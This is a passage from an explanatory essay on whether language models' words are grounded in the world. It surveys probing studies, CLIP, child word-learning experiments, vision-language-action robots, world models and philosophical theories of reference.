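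A system can fail at a new task because it has learned too narrow a rule, whether or not its states are about anything. This matters for how these failures bear on the premise that competence requires grounding. A network that predicts a planet's orbit by continuing an ellipse will be wrong if a second star passes close to the planet. Kepler would have made the same error with his ellipses, although his words certainly referred to planets.

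### A link between scenes and words

Othello-GPT's tokens were all of one kind. Wu, Ma and colleagues (2026) used two kinds in *The Mechanistic Emergence of Symbol Grounding in Language Models*, one for speech and one for descriptions of the scene, to study how a network learns to link them. Their data came from CHILDES, a collection of transcripts of conversations with children that includes notes on what was happening, such as "takes book from mother". The researchers gave "book" in a note and "book" in speech unrelated tokens, so a network could learn that they belong together only from their use in the transcripts.

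They trained networks from scratch to predict the next token, then tested them with pairs of prompts. In one, a note says that a child asked for a new book, the child says "I love this", and the network has to predict the spoken word "book". In the other, the note mentions a toy instead. The score is the difference that the matching note makes:

gain = log *P*("book" after a note about a book) − log *P*("book" after a note about a toy)

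If these probabilities were 0.02 and 0.005, the gain would be log 4, or about 1.39. Wu and colleagues averaged the gain over 100 nouns, using ten prompts for each noun and the other 99 nouns as mismatches.

In Transformers the gain grew steadily during training. At first it depended increasingly on how often a word's two tokens appeared near each other in the transcripts. Later that relationship weakened while the gain kept growing, so co-occurrence does not fully explain the link.

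The link depends on a few attention heads. A head is one of several attention mechanisms that work side by side in each layer. In the 12-layer Transformer, the connection from notes to words was strongest in layers 7 to 9, where certain heads carried information from "book" in the note to the position just before the missing word. After 20,000 training steps, about seven heads per prompt did this on average. When the researchers switched them off, the average −log *P* of the correct word rose from 4.77 to 5.62, so its probability typically fell by more than half. Switching off the same number of random heads made almost no difference.

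The link also formed in Mamba-2, a newer design that is not built on attention. It did not form in LSTMs, an older kind of network, and Wu and colleagues suggest this is because an LSTM compresses what it has read into a running summary and cannot retrieve a particular earlier token.

It is doubtful whether this first version of the experiment shows grounding. The "scene" is also text, and "book" in a note is about a book only because a transcriber saw one. Wu and colleagues accept that the experiment can also be viewed as a study of *symbol binding*, the way a network connects symbols with one another. Harnad's learner with the Chinese dictionary could also make such connections.

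A second version of the experiment is more convincing because the word depends on something a camera recorded. The researchers replaced the notes with photographs, which a separate network trained only on images had turned into vectors. The effect was smaller, but similar heads appeared. As before, switching them off lowered the probability of the correct word more than switching off random heads did. Wu and colleagues also found similar heads in LLaVA-1.5, a 2023 model with 7 billion parameters, but they had not yet systematically tested what those heads do.

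### Do words and pictures have the same structure?

In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues at MIT proposed the *platonic representation hypothesis*, which says that as networks improve, they come to represent the world in increasingly similar ways, even if they learned from different kinds of data. They suggest this happens because all the data comes from the same world. If so, the vectors in a model trained only on text might be arranged like those in a model trained on photographs.

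For part of their evidence, they checked whether pictures that lie close together in an image model have captions that lie close together in a language model. Better language models agreed more with the image models, but the agreement reached only about 0.16 on a scale up to 1. This means that only about one in six of an item's nearest neighbours in one model were also among its nearest neighbours in the other.

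In 2025 Rishi Jha and colleagues showed that a program could learn to translate one text model's vectors into another's without any matched pairs of examples, and that the translations were close to the second model's actual vectors. But both models had learned from text, so the translation does not connect words to anything outside language.

Dominik Schnaus and colleagues (2025) tried to match images with words using only the distances within each set. For example, a program might be given three unlabelled pictures, of a cat, a dog and a truck, and have to work out which is which.

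| Pictures | Distance | Words | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0.2 | "cat" and "dog" | 0.3 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.9 | "cat" and "truck" | 0.9 |
| 2 and 3 | 0.7 | "dog" and "truck" | 0.8 |

If picture 1 is the cat, picture 2 the dog and picture 3 the truck, the distances differ by 0.1, 0 and 0.1, and the squares of these differences add up to 0.02. Swapping the cat and the dog gives 0.06, and the other four arrangements all give more than 0.5, so the program picks the first. It is most likely to confuse the cat and the dog, because swapping them raises the sum the least. Ten pictures can be matched with ten words in 3,628,800 ways, which a computer can still check, but larger sets require approximate methods.

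*The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (Ramidi and Scharp, 2026) reports that Schnaus and colleagues matched up to 100 per cent correctly on a small set of ten categories. When they used blind matching to classify photographs from CIFAR-10, a standard set with ten categories, they were right 51.1 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent for guessing. This is impressive for a method with no labelled examples, but it would be a poor guide to what the words mean.

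Ramidi and Scharp also describe a study by Aho and colleagues in which a program had to match two new words with two new images. Guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time. The program was right about 80 per cent of the time when it already had about 21 correct word-image pairs, and about 90 per cent with 83 pairs. This fits the dictionary studies, which suggested that grounding a small number of words could help ground many others.

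Putnam's argument raised the worry that structure leaves open what words refer to, because his permuted interpretations fit exactly as well as the usual one. Blind matching weakens this worry, since the wrong matches in these experiments often fit measurably worse than the right ones. However, the program only matches one set of vectors with another. The image vectors are connected to cats because somebody photographed cats, and a model trained only on text has no image vectors to match.

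Structure also cannot determine what a token stands for when that structure is symmetrical. Rotating an Othello board 180 degrees swaps A4 and H5, but the starting position looks the same and every legal game remains legal. So nothing in 20 million random games could make Othello-GPT's token "A4" stand for A4 rather than H5.

Ramidi and Scharp accept that different models share much of their structure, but reject the conclusion that this structure belongs to some fundamental level of reality. It could come from the methods that produce the vectors, from the way human brains process information, or from conditions on Earth, where people took all the photographs and wrote all the captions. These are good reasons to doubt that the structure is universal, but they matter less for what "cat" refers to, because a machine can use the word as people on Earth do without a universal structure.

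### Who did what to whom

Networks that come to resemble one another might also come to resemble brains. Caucheteux and King compared language models with recordings of people's brain activity and concluded that models and brains partly converge. The resemblance depended mainly on how well a model could predict words from context.

Ordinary sentences make it hard to tell whether such a resemblance comes from the meanings of the words or from the way they fit together. "The nurse examined the girl" and "The girl examined the nurse" contain the same words with the roles reversed. In *When word order matters*, Fodor, Murawski and Suzuki (2025) designed 108 sentences to separate the effects of word meaning and sentence structure, and recorded the brain activity of 30 people who read them in a 7-tesla scanner.

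The researchers then compared the 108 sentences in pairs, 5,778 in all. For each pair, they calculated how similar the brain activity was and how similar a model's vectors were, then measured how well the two sets of numbers agreed. A model that ignores word order treats the two sentences about the nurse as identical. *When word order matters* reports that Transformer models matched the brain data better than models that ignore word order, but they all matched it poorly, and significantly worse than models that explicitly represent the structure of a sentence, for example by marking who acts and who is acted on.

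The journal eLife judged this evidence solid but noted that the sentences were highly controlled. The result is good evidence that the Transformers arrange sentences differently from brains. It does not show that language models can't tell who examined whom, and current chatbots rarely get such a simple question wrong. The comparison uses a model's whole vector, so two sentences with the same words may look very similar even if a small part of the vector records the difference in roles. Researchers could use a probe to look for that part and an intervention to test whether the model uses it. The study dates from 2025, so it is not evidence about models released since.

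A difference from the brain is not necessarily a defect. Searle allowed that a creature with a different chemistry might think, and a machine could arrange its sentences in an unfamiliar way and still handle them competently.

### What a probe can show about meaning

The hospital database described at the beginning would pass all three steps. A probe could read from its bits whether the girl has a fever. The same probe would fail on a disk of random bits, and if someone changed 38.5 to 36.5, the entry would no longer turn red. The database carries information about fevers and the program uses it, but few people would say that the database means anything by its numbers. Passing the three steps therefore can't be enough for intrinsic meaning.

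Othello-GPT differs from the database because nobody wrote the board into it. Training on lists of moves was enough to produce an internal record of the board, and the interventions show that this record affects the moves. This refutes the idea that a network trained on form alone can contain only statistics about which symbols follow which. Othello-GPT is also a better answer than Cyc or SHRDLU to the complaint that programmers put all the content in. But the researchers supplied the labels "black" and "white" for the probes, and "heads" and "tails" would have worked equally well.

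The method is much easier to use on games and simulated planets than on ordinary language. A computer can work out the correct Othello board from any list of moves, so researchers know exactly what to look for. In 2023 Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark found that linear probes could read the approximate locations of places from the vectors of Llama 2, an ordinary language model. They could check those results against known coordinates, but nobody has a comparable record of everything a nurse takes into account when she looks at 38.5.

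Probing provides better evidence about a model's competence than about whether its tokens refer to anything. Othello-GPT learned to choose legal moves without a board, a camera or a hand, so this skill at least does not require sensorimotor grounding. Better probes will not show whether its token "A4" refers to a square unless we can say what reference requires besides carrying information and using it.

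## 2021–2026: connecting words to images, robots and predicted worlds

Othello-GPT learned only from lists of moves, so nothing connected its tokens to a particular board. Developers can provide such a connection by training networks on words and pictures together. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) described the best-known example, OpenAI's CLIP, which learned from 400 million captioned images from the internet.

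### How captions tie words to pictures

CLIP has two networks. An image encoder turns a picture into a vector, and a text encoder turns a caption into a vector of the same length. In each training step, CLIP takes a batch of pictures with their captions and calculates the cosine between every picture and every caption. Here is a batch of two, with invented numbers:

| | "a girl with a fever" | "a pair of shoes" |
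|---|---|---|
| Photo of the girl | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Photo of the shoes | 0.2 | 0.3 |

CLIP multiplies the cosines by a number that it also learns, say 10, and turns each row into probabilities. For the photo of the girl, the scores are 3 and 1, so the right caption gets a probability of e³/(e³ + e¹), or about 0.88. For the shoes it gets about 0.73. The penalty is −log *p*, as in a language model, or about 0.13 for the girl and 0.31 for the shoes. CLIP does the same with the columns, to find the right picture for each caption, and averages the results. Training then adjusts both encoders to raise the cosines of the correct pairs and lower the others. Real batches contained 32,768 pairs, so each step compared more than a billion combinations.

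To classify a new photo, a user writes several captions, such as "a photo of a dog" and "a photo of a cat", and CLIP picks the one that fits the photo best. On ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition, CLIP was as accurate as a well-known earlier network without using any of the 1.28 million labelled photos that network was trained on.

CLIP can therefore pick out a coconut from several objects, which Bender and Koller's octopus could not do. It also does much the same job as the detectors Harnad proposed, for far more words than he could have tested in 1990. Its link between words and images depends on captions that people wrote, so it would not satisfy Taddeo and Floridi's ban on borrowed meaning.

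The link is much weaker for relations between things. "The dog is chasing the cat" and "The cat is chasing the dog" contain the same words, and *Inference-Time Structural Reasoning for Compositional Vision-Language Understanding* (2026) uses them to explain Winoground, a test with 400 such pairs of captions and matching pairs of images. Under the strictest scoring, a model must prefer the right caption for each image and the right image for each caption. A model that assigned scores at random would succeed one time in six. *Adding simple structure at inference improves Vision-Language Compositionality* (2025) reports that CLIP scores 11.2 per cent on a similar test, which is worse than random. A model can score this low by preferring the same image whichever caption it receives.

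CLIP's training did little to prevent this. A batch seldom contains two captions that differ only in who chases whom, so detecting a dog and a cat is usually enough to find the right picture. *When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words* (2022) gave the problem its usual name, bag-of-words behaviour. CLIP also has trouble matching colours to shapes. *Do VLMs Have Bad Eyes?* (2025) reports that when researchers showed CLIP a red square and a green circle and asked for "a green square", its attention was split between the two.

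Newer models that generate text from images do much better. According to *Test-Time Matching* (2025), GPT-4.1 scored 69.75 per cent on Winoground, and 91.38 per cent with a method that matches two captions to two images all at once. The estimated human score is 85.5 per cent. The method makes the task easier because only two matchings are possible, but the higher score also suggests that the model had more of the relevant information than its first score showed.

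### One child's first words

CLIP learned from 400 million captioned pictures, far more than any child sees. In *Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child*, Vong, Wang and colleagues (2024) tried CLIP's method on recordings from a camera that one child wore at times between the ages of 6 and 25 months. The recordings came to 61 hours of video, about 1 per cent of the child's waking hours, with 600,000 frames and 37,500 transcribed utterances. The network learned to match each utterance with a frame from the same moment.

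Vong and colleagues then gave the network a word, such as "ball", and four frames to choose from. Across 22 words, it chose the right frame 61.6 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. CLIP scored 66.7 per cent on the same test. When the researchers shuffled the utterances so that they no longer matched the frames, a network trained on the shuffled data scored 26.7 per cent. This is good evidence that the original network learned the words from what was in view when people said them.

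The network did much worse with pictures of objects on a white background, which looked different from its training frames. It scored 34.7 per cent on 64 words, while CLIP scored 99.4 per cent. It also confused "hand" with sand, because people mostly talked about the child's hands when the child was playing in sand. In Talking Heads, the speaker could correct such a mistake by pointing. This network had only still frames and could not act or ask questions, although it benefited indirectly from the child's choices about where to look.

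These results count against the view that a learner needs built-in knowledge about language to learn any first words, but we can infer much less from them about verbs or grammar.

### Flowers, without the smell

Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, tested how much a model without a body can learn about things people know through their senses, such as the smell and feel of a flower. They asked four models to rate about 4,400 words and compared the answers with existing ratings by thousands of people. The models rated general features, such as how exciting or large something is, and how much people experience it through each of six senses or through actions with each of five parts of the body. The models at first replied that they had no bodies, so the researchers asked them about human beings in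 general.

People disagree about such ratings, so Xu and colleagues used that disagreement as their standard. The table shows on how many features they found no evidence that a model agreed with individual people less than those people agreed with one another:

| Model | General (of 7) | Sensory (of 6) | Motor (of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 7 | 4 | 2 |
| GPT-3.5 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini | 3 | 0 | 0 |
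| PaLM | 2 | 0 | 0 |

GPT-4 and Gemini had trained on images as well as text. GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 mainly on features related to sight, and how closely a feature was related to sight accounted for about 70 per cent of the variation in improvement. For Gemini and PaLM, the figure was 26 per cent. GPT-4's ratings for touch also improved, although it has no sense of touch, perhaps because people can often see whether something is soft. But the models differed in more than their training on images, and Gemini did not meet the standard on any sensory feature.

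The tested models date from 2023, but the newer DeepSeek-V3 did about as well as GPT-4. *Contextualized sensorimotor norms* reports that Wu, Conde and colleagues substantially improved models' ratings by training the models further on some of the human ratings. This suggests that part of the problem lay in turning what the models had learned into a number on a scale.

The results fit the idea that a body supplies something text does not, especially about movement. Xu and colleagues also suggest another explanation, which is that people seldom describe their movements in writing. Either way, a model could misjudge how much people use their torsos when dealing with flowers and still give good advice about growing them. The ratings measure how closely a model's concepts resemble ours, so they are only indirect evidence of its competence.

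### Robots that take instructions

Robots provide a more direct test of whether words can guide movement. A *vision-language-action model* is a network that takes camera images and an instruction and outputs the next movements of a robot's arm. Developers often start with a model that already handles images and text, then train it on recordings of robots at work. Xiaomi used more than 100,000 hours of real-world recordings for *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026).

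The latest results are respectable for simple jobs. *X-World* (2026) describes a robot given instructions such as "Put all the items on the table into the drawer." It succeeded in 98 of 120 trials, or 81.7 per cent, while π0.5, a 2025 model from the company Physical Intelligence, succeeded in 45 per cent. *World Dreamer v5-lite* (2026) reports 78.8 per cent on four other real-robot tasks, compared with 65 per cent for π0.5.

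Developers usually choose their own tasks, so such percentages are hard to compare between papers. *VLA-REPLICA* (2026) describes a cheap standard set-up that other laboratories can copy. On its tasks, an older method called ACT succeeded in 18 per cent of familiar trials and 8 per cent of altered ones.

New combinations of familiar actions are still difficult for robots, whereas a person who can open a drawer and pick up a cup rarely needs practice to put the cup in the drawer. On RoboCasa365, a set of household tasks in simulated kitchens, World Dreamer v5-lite succeeded in 80.8 per cent of single tasks it had seen in training, 60 per cent of combinations it had seen, and 30.6 per cent of combinations it had not seen.

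A high success rate also does not prove that the robot is following the words. If the only things on the table are a cup and an open drawer, the robot can largely infer the task from the scene. *Grounded Semantic Re-Binding for Robust Instruction Generalization in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) removed this clue by using the same four objects in the same positions for six different tasks. A model called VLA-Adapter made the same movement whatever the instruction and never succeeded. With the paper's changes, the robot succeeded in 50 per cent of trials with familiar instructions and 40 per cent with new wordings.

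This was a small pilot, and the original failure does not mean that all such robots ignore language. But the method is good because it changes only the word and checks whether the arm goes to a different object, much as the Othello-GPT interventions changed one disc and checked the moves. VLA-Adapter had a camera, an arm and a network trained on language, but in this test the words it was given did not affect what it did.

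### Predicting video

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks and formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, thinks machines should first learn how the world behaves by watching it. In 2022 he proposed the *joint-embedding predictive architecture*, or JEPA. A JEPA model for video hides parts of a clip and uses the rest to predict vectors that represent the hidden parts. It doesn't predict pixels because much of what a camera records, such as the exact movement of every leaf on a tree, is unpredictable and of little use.

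A network that predicts its own vectors instead of pixels could make its predictions perfect by giving every clip the same vector, so developers need a way to prevent that. In V-JEPA 2, the vectors to be predicted come from a slowly changing copy of the encoder, which training does not directly adjust to make prediction easier.

Meta trained *V-JEPA 2* (2025) on more than a million hours of internet video. With another 62 hours of unlabelled robot recordings, the researchers trained a second network to predict how a robot's actions would change the scene. They could then give the robot a picture of the result they wanted, such as a cup in a new place. *RoboJEPA* (2026), which takes a similar approach, describes how the planning works:

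1. The encoder turns the current view and the goal picture into vectors.
2. The program tries many sequences of actions and predicts the vector that each would lead to.
3. It keeps the sequences whose predicted vectors are closest to the goal, tries variations on them, and chooses the best.
4. The robot carries out only the first action, looks again and makes a new plan.

The robot chooses the move whose predicted vector is closest to the goal. If the distance would be 0.8 after moving left, 0.3 after moving right and 0.6 after moving up, it moves right. Meta reported success rates of 65 to 80 per cent for picking up unfamiliar objects and putting them down in places the robot had not seen before. *From Generation to Simulation* (2026) reports that planning took about 16 seconds per action, while a comparable method that generates pixels took about 4 minutes.

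V-JEPA 2 is a world model in the full sense, because a robot can use its predictions to choose what to do. But its planner takes goals as pictures, not words, so people still have to turn a request into a picture or a series of pictures. *Frozen in a Frame* (2026) identifies another weakness in this family of models. It proves that a model trained to predict the vector of a single frame cannot learn velocity from that target, because a photo of a ball in mid-air looks the same whether the ball is rising or falling. The paper's remedy is to represent position and motion separately, which also improved planning.

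### LeCun's table

LeCun's argument applies to human-level AI in general, not just robots. He argues that text contains too little of what people know about the world, and that to plan, a system must predict the consequences of its actions. He left Meta in late 2025 and founded AMI Labs, which raised $1.03 billion, according to Financial Express' *AI godfather Yann LeCun’s AMI Labs raises $1 billion funding*. In July 2026 he was still calling language models a dead end (Dina, 2026, *A toddler beats ChatGPT*).

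LeCun often supports the first point with arithmetic. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and he estimates that the optic nerves carry about two million bytes a second. That makes roughly 10¹⁴ bytes, several times the amount of text used to train a large language model. But successive moments of vision are nearly identical, so the number of bytes greatly overstates how much there is to learn from them. Children born blind learn to talk and reason without any of this input. V-JEPA 2 was trained on about 60 times as many hours of video as the child has been awake, yet it falls far short of a four-year-old.

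In a January 2022 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, LeCun predicted that no model trained on text would ever learn that when you push a table, an object on it moves too. He believed that no text explains this, so even a "GPT-5000" would not learn it. But ChatGPT, which appeared that November and at first handled only text, soon answered such questions correctly. Current chatbots can also predict what will happen to a full cup of coffee if you jerk the table.

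LeCun was probably right that hardly anyone writes down the rule. But people do write about its consequences, such as waiters stumbling with full trays and plates sliding about on ships, and a network can learn the rule by learning to predict such passages. His own example may have entered later training text, but this doesn't explain correct answers about trays, rugs and moving trains.

Thorbecke writes in *The next AI race exposes the limits of language* that language models have proved far more grounded than critics expected. She notes that people often cite the deaf and blind writer Helen Keller as evidence that language is the best path to human-like intelligence. Keller is a poor example of learning from text alone, since she could touch, smell and move, and she first connected a word with a thing when her teacher spelled "water" into one of her hands while water ran over the other.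 Her case does show that a person can become highly competent without sight or hearing.

LeCun's claim is stronger when it is limited to physical skill. A chatbot can predict in words that the cup will slide, but catching it requires predicting where it will be a fraction of a second from now, and text is a very inefficient way to learn that. Recent robots provide evidence for this. X-World builds on what a network has learned from video, and *Native Video-Action Pretraining for Generalizable Robot Control* (2026) attributes its robot's gains over an earlier version to training on video and actions together. If AGI has to include physical skill, machines will probably need something like the world models LeCun wants. If it includes only what a person can do at a computer, his argument is much weaker, because models trained mainly on text have already learned many things he thought they could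 not.

### A camera, an arm and the Chinese Room

Searle answered the robot reply by arguing that sensors only supply more symbols. His argument applies to all these machines, and it implies that neither more training data nor better sensors would make them understand.

Supporters of the robot reply still make the same argument, but they can now point to machines that, unlike SHRDLU, are connected to real objects. In a robot that passes the test with four objects, the word "red" affects which real block the arm picks up, and moving the block changes where the arm goes. This answers the complaint that the symbols connect only to other symbols, but no success rate could answer Searle's claim that meaning has to exist for a conscious subject.

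Harnad would expect more from the connection than Searle does, but even the best of these robots are nowhere near passing T3. They also raise a difficulty for the view that general competence depends on sensorimotor grounding. The robots have more of it than any chatbot, yet they struggle to combine two kitchen tasks, while chatbots write working programs. Physical tasks may be harder for machines, so the comparison does not show that grounding is useless, but it does show that a machine can be very capable at desk work with little or no sensorimotor grounding. Coelho Mollo and Millière go further and argue that a body is neither necessary nor sufficient for a machine's internal states to refer to the world.

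## 2023–2026: what would make a model's internal states refer to the world

Coelho Mollo and Millière reach their view about bodies by asking what makes an internal state of a brain or a machine be about something. Philosophers of cognitive science have worked on that question for decades, mostly with animals in mind. Coelho Mollo and Millière take the answer they consider mainstream and apply it to language models.

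They object that sensorimotor grounding only links one representation to another. The same objection rules out relational, communicative and epistemic grounding, which leaves referential grounding. They allow a partial exception for a word such as "and", whose meaning may consist entirely of the inferences the word permits. A model that has learned those inferences from text may mean as much by "and" as anyone does.

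### Information and a history of selection

In the version of the paper published in February 2026, Coelho Mollo and Millière give two conditions for a model's internal state to refer to something in the world. The state must carry information about that thing through a causal connection, as smoke carries information about fire. It must also have a history of selection that gave it the function of carrying that information.

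The first condition alone is too easy to meet, because every effect carries information about its cause. A wet umbrella carries information about rain, but few people would say that it represents rain. The condition also leaves no room for mistakes, because a state that was about whatever caused it could never be wrong.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* explains that these theories make the content of a representation depend at least partly on functions in the biological sense. An item's function is usually what natural selection, or a similar process such as learning, selected it for. A heart pumps blood and also makes a thumping noise, but its function is to pump, because pumping is how past hearts kept animals alive. Some cells in the visual cortex have the function of detecting edges, so they misrepresent when an optical illusion sets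 them off where there is no edge.

The selection theory also explains how a network can be wrong, which Harnad's horse detector left open. On this theory, a network that says "horse" when it sees a badly lit mule has made a mistake if the internal state that produced the word survived training because it responded to horses.

### How text could be enough

A model that learns only from text has no direct contact with kettles, but the text was written by people who have used them. Coelho Mollo and Millière think this indirect link is enough for the first condition. Most of us have never been near enriched uranium, yet our thoughts refer to it because we learned about it through a chain of people and books that leads back to the uranium itself. Coelho Mollo and Millière see the model as another link in such a chain. They admit that a model depends on people's contact with the world for everything,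 whereas a person depends on other people's contact only for some things.

The second condition is harder to meet. During its first training, a model's job is to predict the next token, and success depends only on text. The paper calls this the *proximate* function. The argument requires an *ultimate* function, a further job that the model does by predicting tokens and whose success depends on how the world is.

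Their main argument is that feedback training supplies one. They imagine raters who compare pairs of answers and always prefer the more accurate one. A common method called direct preference optimisation then adjusts the model to lower this penalty:

penalty = −log σ(β × [log(*p*₁/*q*₁) − log(*p*₂/*q*₂)])

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the probabilities the model now gives to the preferred and rejected answers, *q*₁ and *q*₂ are the probabilities it gave them before this training, and σ(*x*) is 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). The number β controls how far the model may drift from its earlier behaviour, and we can set it to 1.

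Suppose the model is asked how hot the water is in a kettle that has just boiled. The raters prefer "about 100 °C" to "about 60 °C", and the model initially gives these answers probabilities of 0.4 and 0.5. Before training changes these probabilities, the bracket is zero and the penalty is about 0.69. If training moves them to 0.6 and 0.3, the penalty falls to about 0.34. Training also strengthens the states inside the network that helped to favour the first answer. On this argument, those states persist because they carry information about the temperature of boiled water, so carrying it is now their function.

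An internal state can have a function and fail to perform it, as a damaged heart does, so a chatbot that invents facts may still refer to the things it is wrong about. But the argument covers only the subjects on which training rewarded accuracy. A model might therefore refer to kettles but not to medieval coins, even if it wrote equally well about both.

The authors are more tentative about next-token prediction alone. There are far more ways to describe a situation than there are situations, so a network can predict text much more efficiently by tracking the situation and working out the words from that. Othello-GPT did something like this with the board. But games have fixed rules and a small set of pieces, and they expect the argument to work for ordinary text only in limited areas.

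The two conditions also explain why cameras and bodies matter less than one might expect. CLIP is trained only to pair pictures with captions, so Coelho Mollo and Millière doubt that its states have the function of tracking anything beyond the pairing. In SayCan, a robot from 2022, a language model broke instructions into steps and a separate system moved the arm. The language model learned nothing from whether the arm succeeded, so the arm added nothing to what the model's words referred to. Coelho Mollo and Millière note in their later post that vision-language-action models are different because success and failure in handling objects directly shape some of their internal states.

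### The twin with no history

If reference depends on a model's history, two identical models can differ in what their internal states refer to. Coelho Mollo and Millière accept this. In a thought experiment they call Swamp LLM, one model is trained normally. Another is never trained, but its random parameters happen to match the first model's exactly. The first model's states refer to things and the second's do not, because no process selected the second model's states for a function. A short period of training could start to give them functions.

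The twins in this example have the same parameters, so they give the same probabilities to every possible text. The twin that refers to nothing would pass every exam the other passes and could do the same desk work. If this theory of reference is correct, a lack of reference cannot by itself make a machine fail at anything. General competence could require grounding only in the sense that any practical way of building a competent machine also gives its states a reference. That may well be true, but it would not support a sceptic's argument that missing reference limits ability.

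The philosopher Jumbly Grindrod thinks it odd that a relatively marginal stage of training should decide whether a model means anything, since models were already impressive before that stage. The paper replies that the quality of an output and whether it has intrinsic meaning are separate questions, because very simple animals have states with intrinsic meaning and a complicated system might lack them. This reply is consistent, but it implies that grounding, in the paper's sense, isn't what makes a model good at its work.

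Defining functions without history would avoid the strange verdict on the twins. Robert Cummins proposed in 1975 that a part's function is what it contributes now to some ability of the whole system. Both twins would then have the same functions. This definition also fits research on networks better, since researchers usually ask how a network does its present tasks. But somebody must decide which of the network's present outputs count as successes, and if the users decide, some of the meaning again comes from outside the network.

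### Facts or beliefs about facts?

The penalty formula above depends on the probabilities of two texts and a record of which one a person preferred, and it has no term for a kettle. *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* bases an objection on this kind of dependence. It accepts the selection theory for the sake of argument and concludes that a model's states represent which words occur together until feedback training redirects them towards human beliefs.

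Suppose all the raters wrongly believe that any child with a temperature of 38.5 °C needs antibiotics. Training will then favour the states that produce this false answer. Those states are useful because they track what raters think, so it is at least unclear whether they have the function of tracking what children need.

Selection theories face a similar problem with animals. A frog flicks its tongue at small dark moving things, most of which are flies. Because the two went together, natural selection favoured snapping at small dark moving things as much as catching flies. It is therefore unclear whether the frog's internal state means "fly", "food" or "small dark moving thing". The same question arises for a model, because "hot" and "what people call hot" go together almost as reliably.

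The objection is serious, but it proves less than it may seem to. Pupils also learn by pleasing teachers who are sometimes wrong, and they normally learn about the subject rather than the teacher. The strength of the objection also depends on how the feedback works. Raters who look up the answer before judging tie the reward more closely to the facts. When a computer rewards a program for passing its tests, the reward doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the program, although someone chose the tests. Researchers could test the objection by finding topics on which raters were predictably wrong and checking whether anything inside the model separates the true answers from the ones raters preferred.

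*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* adds that a system can have world-relevant competence, at least in the case of understanding, without its states being directed at the world. So two opposed readings of the same theory, one on which models refer to the world and one on which they don't, are both compatible with the models' competence.

A simpler machine raises the opposite problem. Commenting on Coelho Mollo and Millière's post, Wojciech Kryszak mentions the PID controller, a device of the kind that keeps an oven at a set temperature. Engineers adjust it until its internal states guide it well, so it seems to qualify. The "temp" column in the hospital database seems to qualify too, since its designers kept it because it carries information about patients. Designers already have meanings in mind when they select, but so do raters, so this doesn't seem a reason to exclude only the designers'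 selection. Coelho Mollo and Millière would probably do better to accept the controller, since they already hold that edge-detecting cells represent edges and understand nothing about them. Referring to the world would then be a common and rather modest achievement.

### Borrowing reference from speakers

Matthew Mandelkern, a philosopher, and Tal Linzen, a linguist, proposed a shorter route to reference in 2024, starting from Kripke's account of names. Many people know the mathematician Giuseppe Peano only as the discoverer of certain axioms of arithmetic, which Richard Dedekind actually found first. They still refer to Peano when they use his name, because they got it from others in a chain that leads back to him. What is in a speaker's head does not have to single him out. If wandering ants left marks in the shape of the word "Peano", the marks would refer to nobody, because no such chain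 connects them to him.

A language model's text resembles the speaker's more than the ants'. The model was trained on words with a history of use, and Mandelkern and Linzen conclude that this history may be enough for its words to refer. The same applies to Bender and Koller's octopus, which could not pick out a coconut but got the word over the cable from people who used it to refer to coconuts.

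Kripke thought that to join the chain, someone who picks up a name must intend to use it for the same thing as the person she learned it from. If he called his pet aardvark "Napoleon", he would not be referring to the emperor. People disagree about whether a model has such an intention, or needs one. A parrot that repeats "Peano" also has the right history, but most people would hesitate to say that it refers to a mathematician.

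New names are a further problem. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Bibliotechnism, the Novel Reference Problem, and the Attitudes of LLMs*, examine the idea that models are cultural technologies like photocopiers or printing presses, which pass on content without creating any. They argue that even a new sentence can inherit its meaning from human text. But a model can also use a new name for a new thing. Suppose a chatbot reads a year of nursing notes, notices a group of patients whose fever returns on the third day, and starts calling them "the rebounders". No earlier speaker used that word for those patients, so the chatbot has nobody to borrow its reference from.

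Lederman and Mahowald point out that such cases would be explained if the model had beliefs, desires and intentions. On one philosophical view, interpretationism, a system has these attitudes if assuming that it does explains its behaviour well, so even quite simple creatures can have them. One could instead say that "the rebounders" refers to nothing until a nurse reads the report and starts using the name. That seems strained if another program has already used the list to order blood tests for the right patients.

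In a 2021 book, Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever argued that philosophers should loosen their human-centered theories of reference so that the theories could apply to machines. In *Going Whole Hog* (2025), they claim that systems such as ChatGPT have understanding, beliefs, desires, knowledge and intentions, but they make no claim about consciousness.

Cappelen and Dever start from what chatbots plainly do and infer mental states from it. ChatGPT answers questions. Answering a question, they argue, involves understanding it and, when things go well, knowing the answer. Knowing something involves believing it, and giving an answer is an action, which involves an intention. When critics say that models lack something, such as a body or reliable reasoning, Cappelen and Dever reply either that models have it or that some people lack it too, and nobody denies that those people think.

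The argument depends almost entirely on its first step, the claim that chatbots answer questions. ELIZA asked its users questions, in some sense of "asked", but we shouldn't infer that it was curious. Cappelen and Dever defend the literal reading for current chatbots, whose answers are vastly better, but a critic will accept "answers questions" only in a sense that doesn't yet imply understanding. The comparison with people is also weaker than it looks, because a text-only model lacks every sense and all movement, whereas a blind person lacks sight and a paralysed person lacks movement. Still, the argument shows that a critic needs to explain why a particular lack matters, beyond the fact that most people don't share it.

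### Structure with the right causes

Vectors in different models come to have similar arrangements. Ramidi and Scharp argue that this shared structure can help solve the grounding problem and that it undermines the octopus example. In their view, a vector carries no semantic information on its own. If you train the same network twice from different random starting points, the vector for "cat" will point in a different direction each time, but its relations to the vectors for other words will stay much the same.

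Their own best example shows that a word's place in a shared structure does not by itself reveal whether it refers to anything. Dragons do not exist, yet "dragon" has almost the same position among English words as its Portuguese equivalent has among Portuguese words, close to "serpent" and "monster". Pictures of dragons also lie close to pictures of serpents.

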